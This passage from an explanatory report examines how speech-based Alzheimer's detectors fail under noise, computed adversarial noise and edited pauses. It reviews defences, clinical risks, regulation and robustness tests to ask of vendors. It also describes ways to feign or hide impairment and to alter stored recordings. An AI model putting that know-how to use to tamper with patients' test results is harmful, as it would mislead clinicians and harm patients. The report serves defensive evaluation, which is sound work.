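The table shows how much the method reduced the gap in accuracy between noisy and clean test recordings when the software had to estimate the noise, as it would in practice.

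| Noise in training recordings | Classifier | Accuracy on clean speech, before → after | Gap between noisy and clean tests, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups at 20 dB | Convolutional | 54.1% → 67.4% | 45.8 → 8.9 points |
| Both groups at 20 dB | wav2vec 2.0 | 70.3% → 77.3% | 27.8 → 9.0 points |
| Both groups at 40 dB | Convolutional | 77.2% → 69.7% | 7.6 → 1.1 points |
| Both groups at 40 dB | wav2vec 2.0 | 81.5% → 82.4% | 1.4 → 0.1 points |
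| Controls at 20 dB, patients at 40 dB | Convolutional | 51.3% → 68.2% | 48.2 → 8.5 points |
| Controls at 20 dB, patients at 40 dB | wav2vec 2.0 | 53.6% → 77.6% | 41.9 → 8.6 points |

The method helped most where the original shortcut was strongest. When the noise was faint in both groups, the method made the convolutional network less accurate on clean speech, probably because there was little bias to remove and the extra noise hid useful detail. Most of the remaining gap came from errors in estimating the noise. When the team used the true noise instead of an estimate, the gap for the convolutional network at 20 dB shrank to about two points.

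Cleaning the recordings seems simpler, and it removed most of the shortcut from the Pitt corpus. But Amiri and Kodrasi warn that noise-reduction software distorts speech, and that a classifier may mistake the distortion for a sign of disease. If the two groups' recordings have different noise, the distortion will also differ and become a new shortcut.

Another approach is to find the direction in which noise usually shifts the network's internal numbers, then remove that component from the numbers for every recording. Kopar and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to be enough for Alzheimer's classifiers. In their experiments, the shift depended on whether they added noise or echo, how strong the added noise or echo was, and whether the input contained speech, so removing one direction would leave the others in place.

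In September 2026, Sun, Suresh Chandra and colleagues reported the most impressive figures for Alzheimer's detection in *Robust Cross-Domain Speech-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection via Iterative Adversarial Self-Training*. They adapted classifiers to a new collection of recordings, which raised the accuracy of one classifier trained on the Pitt corpus from 58.1% to 87.5% on that collection.

"Adversarial" here means that one part of the system learns to identify which collection a recording came from, while another part changes the speech features to make this harder. The classifier then labels the new recordings, trains on the labels it is most confident about, and repeats. The team didn't attack the classifier with computed noise or edited pauses.

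The improvement is also uncertain because few clips were left for testing. The new collection had 74 clips, and the team used 80% of them for adaptation. The reported percentages match 43 correct labels out of 74 before adaptation and 14 out of 16 afterwards, and the second result has a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 97%. The team had also cut long recordings into several clips and doesn't describe keeping each speaker's clips in the same set, so the classifier may have adapted to some of the voices in the test.

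### Why noise reduction can miss computed noise

In *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to remove computed noise from speech. The attack targeted software that recognises people by their voices, not software that detects disease. The researchers measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the software is set to accept strangers as often as it rejects the right person. Guessing would give a rate of 50%.

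The table shows their results for male speakers when the attacker knew the recognition model. PESQ estimates sound quality, and 4.5 is the best score.

| Treatment | Equal error rate | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech, no attack | 1.2% | 4.50 |
| Attack, no defence | 56.7% | 3.64 |
| Noise reduction trained on ordinary noise | 56.6% | 3.65 |
| Smoothing the waveform | 38.7% | 3.28 |
| Noise reduction trained on this attack | 30.7% | 4.03 |
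| Audio compression (AAC) | 21.6% | 3.08 |
| Rounding each sample | 18.5% | 3.31 |
| Adding random noise at 25 dB | 13.0% | 3.16 |

The noise-reduction program trained on ordinary noise made almost no difference. Its training noise was at 28 to 36 dB and the computed noise was at about 31 dB, so volume doesn't explain the failure. More likely, the computed noise was too unlike the training noise for the program to remove it.

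Training the same kind of program on the attack itself helped, but the error rate was still about 25 times the original. This approach worked much better against noise that a network generates in one pass, reducing the error rate from 18.6% to 1.3%, but a defender can't count on facing that easier attack. Chen and colleagues removed the noise almost completely only when they trained the generator and the remover together, which requires the attacker's cooperation. That could suit a person who disguises a voice for privacy and later wants to restore it.

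Adding random noise worked best in this comparison, but its effect is limited. In the linear example from the start of this reference, the attacker's shifts lowered z by 0.115. Random noise would move z slightly up or down without removing that drop. It helps against real networks because they are not linear, and it can disturb the precise pattern that the attack depends on. The attacker in this experiment had not prepared for added noise.

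Schwarzer and colleagues also found that random noise partly protected speech-denoising programs, but only when it was loud enough to harm their normal performance. They expect an attacker who knew about the defence could get around it. The same trade-off would probably affect Alzheimer's detection, since noise at 20 dB already changes some labels.

Attackers can also target the denoising program itself. Schwarzer and colleagues made four such programs output gibberish, and one had the same design as a program Chen and colleagues used for defence. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest combining several models or switching between them at random, because noise computed for one often fails on another. This may help less with Alzheimer's classifiers if all the models use the same public speech network.

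### Proposals for pauses

None of these methods would remove an added pause, because denoisers do not remove silence. A defence against added pauses would have to change how the classifier represents pauses or limit how much one recording can affect the result. The ideas below are proposals that no one appears to have tested against pause edits.

One is to make the switch between pause marks gradual, for example at the half-second boundary between a comma and a full stop in Yuan and colleagues' scheme. BERT turns each mark into a list of numbers, so software could mix the two lists for pauses between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds:

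e(t) = (1 − w) · e(comma) + w · e(full stop), where w = (t − 0.4) / 0.2

Here t is the length of the pause and e is its list of numbers. The value of w rises from 0.4 at 0.48 seconds to 0.6 at 0.52 seconds, so the input changes only a fifth as much as before. This would reduce the effect of small timing errors, but it would do little against the attack on WavBERT, which mostly added or deleted whole marks.

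Another idea is to average the scores from several recordings of the same person. With five recordings, an edit that lowers one score by 0.10 lowers the average by only 0.02. Averaging would also even out some of the day-to-day variation in a person's pauses. But it doesn't reduce the effect of the edits in this way if the attacker can alter every recording. Amiri and Kodrasi's wav2vec 2.0 classifier averaged its output over 11 recordings per speaker, and their attack succeeded because they altered all 11.

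If only one recording is available, software could make a second version. *CoSTA* (2026) describes an Alzheimer's detection system that transcribes a recording, reads the transcript aloud in a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice, and averages the classifier's probabilities for the two versions. The system is meant to improve accuracy, but it might also weaken an attack. If the classifier gives the synthetic version of a healthy person's speech a 0.30 probability of Alzheimer's, an attacker would have to raise the original's probability above 0.70 to bring the average above 0.50. However, the synthetic version copies the voice in the altered recording and uses its automatic transcript, so some of the alteration could carry over.

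### Checking every possible pause edit

Unlike with sound, a tester can try every small edit to a transcript's pause marks. A 100-word transcript with no pause marks has 99 gaps between words, so with three possible marks there are 99 × 3 = 297 ways to add one. There are 4,851 ways to choose two gaps and nine ways to fill each pair, so there are 4,851 × 9 = 43,659 ways to add two marks. In general, there are C(99, k) · 3ᵏ ways to add k marks, where C(99, k) is the number of ways to choose k gaps.

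| Marks added | Versions | Time at 1,000 versions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 297 | 0.3 seconds |
| 2 | 43,659 | 44 seconds |
| 3 | 4,234,923 | 71 minutes |
| 4 | 304,914,456 | 3.5 days |

The speed of 1,000 versions per second is an assumption, but one or two edits are clearly manageable. The counts are the same for a transcript that already has marks, because each gap still allows three edits.

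If none of the 297 versions changes the label, the tester has proved that no single pause edit can change this model's label for this transcript. A failed attack proves much less, because a better search might have succeeded. To prove the same for up to two edits, the tester has to check the 297 single edits and the 43,659 pairs. The greedy search on WavBERT checked only a small fraction of those pairs.

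Developers could report the share of test transcripts that the model labels correctly and that keep their label after every permitted edit. For WavBERT with one edit, this share is at most the 70–72% that Zhu and colleagues measured. It may be lower because their search didn't always choose an edit that would reverse the label.

The proof covers only the transcripts and edits that the tester checked, not a new patient, a changed word or a third pause edit. It doesn't show that the label is correct, and a classifier that ignores pauses would pass. Failing the check doesn't prove that a patient is at risk, since the edit that changes the label may put a pause where people rarely stop.

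Edits to the recording itself are harder to test exhaustively, because a pause can have any length and the speech recogniser may change the words around it. A tester could try 20 pause lengths in each of the 99 gaps, making 1,980 altered recordings, but the result would apply only to those lengths. Testing every version of computed noise is impossible. Even if each of the 80,000 samples in a five-second recording could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be 3^80,000 versions.

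## What does this mean for clinical use?

A wrong label does the most harm when nobody checks it. In 2026, speech tests mostly help decide who should have further tests. A false alarm therefore usually leads to a blood test or a clinic visit, while a patient with Alzheimer's whom the software labels healthy may get no follow-up.

### Where speech tests are in use

Drug companies use speech tests to find volunteers for Alzheimer's trials. Many of these trials need people with a build-up of the protein amyloid in the brain, which doctors often confirm with a scan or a sample of spinal fluid. A cheap test beforehand means that fewer people without the build-up go through these procedures. The German company ki:elements sells such a test. Its software phones people, assesses them for ten minutes through an automated voice agent and calculates a score. In May 2026 the company announced results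 from 736 people in five groups.

Others want to use speech in ordinary health care. The Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation (2026), a US charity, suggests that digital markers such as speech could help doctors decide who should get a blood test and when. Researchers at Penn State University are developing a screening test that takes less than a minute, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Could Detect Early Signs of Alzheimer's in Under a Minute*. Their software adapts its prompts to the person's answers, so a transcription error early in the test could change the next question as well as the score.

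*Speech‐based digital cognitive assessment for clinical trials* (König, Tröger and colleagues, 2026) is the peer-reviewed study behind the ki:elements announcement. Four of its authors work for the company. Participants learned a list of words, then named as many animals as they could in a minute. The software transcribed the answers and combined 70 measurements, including pauses and the time between words, into a score that is higher for people with better cognition. Picture descriptions don't count towards this score, so the results of the attack on WavBERT don't apply to it directly. But the score does depend on speech recognition. If the software misses the word "horse", it counts one animal too few and records a pause that didn't happen.

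In the largest group, 415 patients in Swedish primary care, the score separated impaired from unimpaired people with an AUC of 0.82. In two German studies with 159 participants, the AUC was 0.70. The announcement describes a voice agent that calls people at home, but the Swedish patients took the test in a clinic, on an app, with staff to help. The AUC for detecting amyloid was also highest in the Swedish group, at 0.74. Among people tested by phone, it was 0.69 in Barcelona and 0.56 in Scotland, where the confidence interval (0.34 to 0.74) included 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing. For the protein tau, the Barcelona group matched the Swedish AUC of 0.82, but only seven of its members had abnormal tau.

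König and colleagues report no test on altered or noisy recordings. Their software checked signal quality, and they left out people whose recordings were incomplete or unusable. They acknowledge that this may have biased the results, because those people may have been more severely ill or had more technical trouble. A clinic would need to know how often recordings fail and would have to offer another test to patients whose recordings do.

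Many people score close to the study's cut-offs. For amyloid, the cut-off was 0.46, and the Swedish patients who complained of cognitive problems but had no diagnosed impairment averaged 0.51 (standard deviation 0.14). A drop of 0.05 would therefore put the average member of this group on the wrong side, but the study doesn't measure how far a poor phone line moves the score. König and colleagues write that the score is not a diagnostic tool and should not be used alone to make a diagnosis.

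### When the recordings are fine but the people are different

A classifier can also fail on unaltered recordings. In *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment*, Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on ADReSSo and tested it, unchanged, on 22 residents of retirement homes. Its specificity (the share of healthy people it labelled healthy) fell from 83.3% on the ADReSSo test set to 52.5%, while its sensitivity (the share of impaired people it labelled impaired) stayed at about 70%.

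The classifier used 100 measurements of language from Whisper transcripts. Several things changed at once, so it is hard to say what caused the drop in performance. The residents were about nine years older on average than the people in the ADReSSo test set. Eight spoke Spanish, and the team used software to translate their transcripts into English. None had a dementia diagnosis, so the team counted anyone who scored 26 or less on the Mini-Mental State Examination as impaired, which is a much finer distinction than the one the classifier had learned.

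Only eight of the 22 residents were unimpaired, so a specificity of 52.5% means the classifier correctly classified about four of them on average over ten rounds of training. The paper's confidence interval of 39% to 66% reflects differences between the training rounds. The Wilson interval for four people out of eight is wider, from 22% to 78%. On a separate set of 54 English picture descriptions, specificity was 74.1%. The result from the retirement homes is a reason to test a product locally before using it, but a poor estimate of how well the product would do elsewhere.

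Lima and colleagues also tried reporting three levels of risk instead of two labels. Scores up to 45% were green, scores above 65% were red, and those in between were amber. A person with a score of 52% would then get "uncertain" instead of "Alzheimer's", and an alteration would have to move a score by at least 20 points to turn a green result red. When the team counted only the green and red results, specificity rose to 96.7% on the ADReSSo test set and 73.5% in the retirement homes, although sensitivity in the homes fell from 70% to 53%. People with amber results still need an assessment, which means more work for doctors.

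### What lower accuracy means for patients

A benchmark in which half the speakers are ill makes a screening test look better than it would in practice. Suppose that 10% of the people who take a test have the disease. The share of positive results that are correct is

PPV = (sensitivity × 0.10) / (sensitivity × 0.10 + (1 − specificity) × 0.90)

PPV stands for positive predictive value. The table gives the results for 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

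| Sensitivity / specificity | Patients found | Patients missed | False alarms | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 80% | 80 | 20 | 180 | 31% |
| 68% / 68% | 68 | 32 | 288 | 19% |
| 80% / 68% | 80 | 20 | 288 | 22% |
| 68% / 80% | 68 | 32 | 180 | 27% |
| Lima and colleagues, ADReSSo (69.4% / 83.3%) | 69 | 31 | 150 | 32% |
| Lima and colleagues, retirement homes (70.0% / 52.5%) | 70 | 30 | 428 | 14% |

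If both rates fall from 80% to 68%, the test misses 12 more patients and produces 108 more false alarms. One edit per transcript caused a fall of about this size for WavBERT, but it is only an illustration here because a clinic would not meet the most damaging edit in every transcript. If half the group were ill, as in the benchmarks, the share of positive results that are correct would fall from 80% to 68%.

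The direction of the errors also matters, because healthy people outnumber patients nine to one in this example, so losing specificity adds far more errors than losing the same amount of sensitivity. Loud noise pushed the scores of one Alzheimer's classifier towards "Alzheimer's" and echo pushed them towards "healthy", so a noisy waiting room might produce something like the third row of the table, and a bare, echoing office something like the fourth.

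A false alarm can frighten a healthy person for weeks and lead to a blood test, a brain scan or a lumbar puncture. It may also stay in the medical record. Saunders and colleagues say it is unclear how much people would have to tell insurers about findings from their speech. They have also seen models trained on small Mandarin datasets produce many false positives in Taiwan's wider population, and warn that doctors could then treat those people wrongly.

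If the test misses a patient, it can delay treatment. Antibody drugs against amyloid work best in the earliest symptomatic stages, and some people with memory problems have a treatable condition, such as depression or a vitamin deficiency, that a doctor would have looked for. False reassurance may also stop the patient from seeking help again.

A trial can accept more missed patients than a screening programme can. Someone the software wrongly rejects loses a place in the trial but can still see a doctor about any symptoms, while someone it wrongly selects may have a lumbar puncture for no benefit. The same product may therefore need a different threshold for recruitment than for screening.

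### Accidents

Recordings can change unintentionally on their way to the classifier. An ordinary phone call carries a narrower range of frequencies than the benchmark recordings. Many mobile networks stop transmitting while the caller is silent, and the receiving end fills the gap with artificial noise, so the background sound in a pause may come from the network rather than the room. This is a problem for any classifier that has learned to use background noise. Internet calls can also lengthen or shorten silences slightly to compensate for late data. Under the pause scheme by Yuan and colleagues, a change of 0.04 seconds in a pause can turn a comma into a full stop.

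The software that prepares the file can do more damage. Trimming the silence at both ends removes the time a person took to start speaking. If the software also cuts long silences in the middle, for example to save storage, it deletes the hesitations that the classifier uses to detect Alzheimer's, and it does so mostly in patients' recordings.

Sometimes the recording is accurate and the speaker is hesitant. Flash.gr's *Μελέτη*, a Greek report of a New York Times story from November 2026, describes a 76-year-old woman in a speech study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Two years later, she paused somewhat more often and for longer, but she still had no cognitive impairment. The researchers said such changes can come from normal ageing, changes in the voice or movement, or processes in the brain. A classifier that relies on pauses could raise her score whatever the cause.

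### People who want a particular result

Some people have a reason to appear ill, such as to claim disability benefits or escape responsibility for a contract or a crime, while others want to appear well because they fear losing a driving licence or a job. People can try to appear ill or well without knowing anything about machine learning.

A person could try to feign impairment by speaking slowly, saying little and pausing before verbs. This might work, since WavBERT misclassified healthy speakers as ill when pauses were added. But those pauses were only punctuation marks in the text, and nobody asked volunteers to try it aloud.

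Hiding an impairment is harder in a clinic, where the patient has to come up with the words unaided. At home, a person could write down the word list while the voice agent reads it out, or read the names of animals from a sheet of paper. Saunders and colleagues report that some participants who couldn't complete a remote test asked their grandchildren to do it for them. These families seem to have meant well, but this distorts the result as much as fraud would. The team recommends software that checks whether the voice is the patient's, which would detect a grandchild taking the test but not a patient reading from notes.

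A person could also disguise the speech itself. ClaritySpeech, a privacy system by Woszczyk and colleagues, rewrites a person's words and reads them aloud in a copy of their voice. In a memory clinic, this would hide the signs of Alzheimer's that the doctor needs to hear.

ClaritySpeech weakened detectors that work from text (average F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.59 on ADReSS) more than those that work from sound (0.64 to 0.55). We can't tell from F1 alone how many patients were classified as healthy. Because ClaritySpeech replaces every sound in the recording, we also can't infer from its results how a small edit would affect detection.

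For now, the method would be awkward to use against a clinical test. On an ordinary processor, it took about six times as long as the speech, which is too slow for a live call, though faster hardware would help. The copied voice scored 0.50 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match and an unrelated synthetic voice scored 0.12, so a voice check might detect the difference. In a word-list recall test, rewriting a sentence more fluently would not supply a word the patient had forgotten.

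### Outsiders with access to the files

To add computed noise, someone would have to alter the file between the test and the analysis. That person could be a hacker or an employee of the clinic or the software company. The motive might be to discredit a relative in a dispute over a will, deny someone insurance or sabotage a competitor's drug trial.

An attack using computed noise seems unlikely in a supervised clinic. Staff know who the patient is and use the clinic's own microphone, and the recording usually goes straight to the software. Someone with enough access to compute the noise and alter the file could probably change the result in the database or swap two patients' files instead. Computed noise has an advantage only if the attacker can reach the audio but not the result, and someone might later check the recording by listening to it. A doctor who sees a surprising result would also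 normally repeat the test.

That is a good argument against spending most of a security budget on inaudible noise. But it does not show that the classifier is safe to use, because codecs, trimming and fan noise can alter recordings without an attacker, and can affect every patient at a clinic in the same way. Remote tests also remove most of the supervision that the argument depends on. On present evidence, accidental changes deserve the most attention, followed by cheating by people who take the test at home. Attacks on stored files matter least for an individual patient, but they matter more for a national screening programme or a large trial, because a single intruder could alter thousands of recordings.

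### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by their surroundings, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. Developers must also guard, where appropriate, against attacks that use inputs designed to make a model err. The article therefore covers both a noisy room and computed noise, but it doesn't specify how much noise or how many pause edits a speech test must withstand.

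These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most medical AI counts as high-risk because an outside body has to assess it before sale. The duties were due to apply to such products from 2 August 2027, but the EU amended the Act and moved the date to 2 August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. These systems include software that life and health insurers use to assess a person's risk, so an insurer that used a speech score in this way would have to comply sooner than a hospital's supplier.

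One reason for the delay, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is that the technical standards are late. These standards are meant to define general terms such as "robustness" in ways a developer can test. The Commission may also limit duties under the Act where medical device law already gives equal protection, and Taylor Wessing notes that a separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework. The details could therefore change again before 2028. Device law already requires medical software to perform reliably and repeatably and to protect against unauthorised access.

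In the United States, cybersecurity requirements are firmer than robustness requirements. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies seeking permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell an internet-connected device to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. They must also list the device's software components and have processes that give reasonable assurance that it is secure. The FDA explained what to submit in guidance finalised in June 2025. These rules deal mainly with intruders and faulty code, so a classifier can meet them even if background noise from a fan changes its result.

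The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists model evasion, the use of altered inputs to cause a wrong answer, among the threats that companies should consider. It also recommends evidence that a device works in the people and conditions it is meant for. FDA guidance is not legally binding, however, and the draft sets no pass mark for altered recordings. Legal requirements also depend on how a company describes its product. The section 524B duty applies only to devices that need an FDA submission, and a tool that a drug company uses to sort trial volunteers may not need one.

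### Tests to ask for before buying

A buyer can test a detector without waiting for the standards. In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) describe a way to test software that detects epileptic seizures in brain recordings, and much of it would suit speech. They leave the detector unchanged and alter its input in 14 ways, including faulty sensors, electrical hum and both of the gradient attacks described earlier. They apply most of the alterations at several strengths and report how far performance falls compared with unaltered recordings. They argue that an attack is a useful test even when nobody expects a real attacker, because it finds weak points that ordinary noise may miss.

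Mohammadi and Zarei also argue that these simulated changes make a separate test on another collection unnecessary. For speech, the results from the retirement homes are a reason to disagree. The group recorded there was older than the ADReSSo speakers, partly Spanish-speaking, and much more mildly impaired, and filters or added noise can't simulate those differences.

A hospital, trial sponsor or regulator could ask for the following tests. For each test, the company should keep the classifier and its threshold fixed and report changes towards "ill" and towards "healthy" separately.

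1. Test the product on local people, including those with borderline results. If the true specificity is about 80%, measuring it to within 5 points takes about 250 healthy people.
2. Record the same people twice within two weeks and count the labels that change. Without this figure, nobody can tell whether a change after an alteration is unusual.
3. Send one set of recordings through every phone network, app and compression format that the service accepts, then compare the scores. Repeat this with silence trimming and noise reduction switched on and off.
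4. Add noise and echo at several strengths, up to the point where the product rejects the recording. The company should also state how many real recordings it rejects, and from whom.
5. Give the classifier equally long clips of background sound from patients and healthy people, with no speech in them, to check for shortcuts.
6. Lengthen, shorten, add and delete single pauses in the sound, both at random and where they do the most harm. If the product uses pause marks, check every single edit to the transcript as well.
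7. Let an independent laboratory attack the model with full access, under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory should compute new noise for any version that has a defence, and save the altered recordings as ordinary audio files before testing them.
8. Ask healthy volunteers to feign impairment, and ask others to cheat on the remote version with notes or a helper. Compare the results with and without a member of staff in the room.
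9. Run all the stored test recordings again whenever the company updates the speech recogniser, even if the classifier itself stays the same.

The buyer should set the pass marks before seeing any results, based on the consequences of a wrong label. For a screening programme with 10% prevalence, for example, a buyer might reject any product that produces more than 20 extra false alarms per 1,000 people over an ordinary phone line, which is a drop in specificity of about two percentage points.
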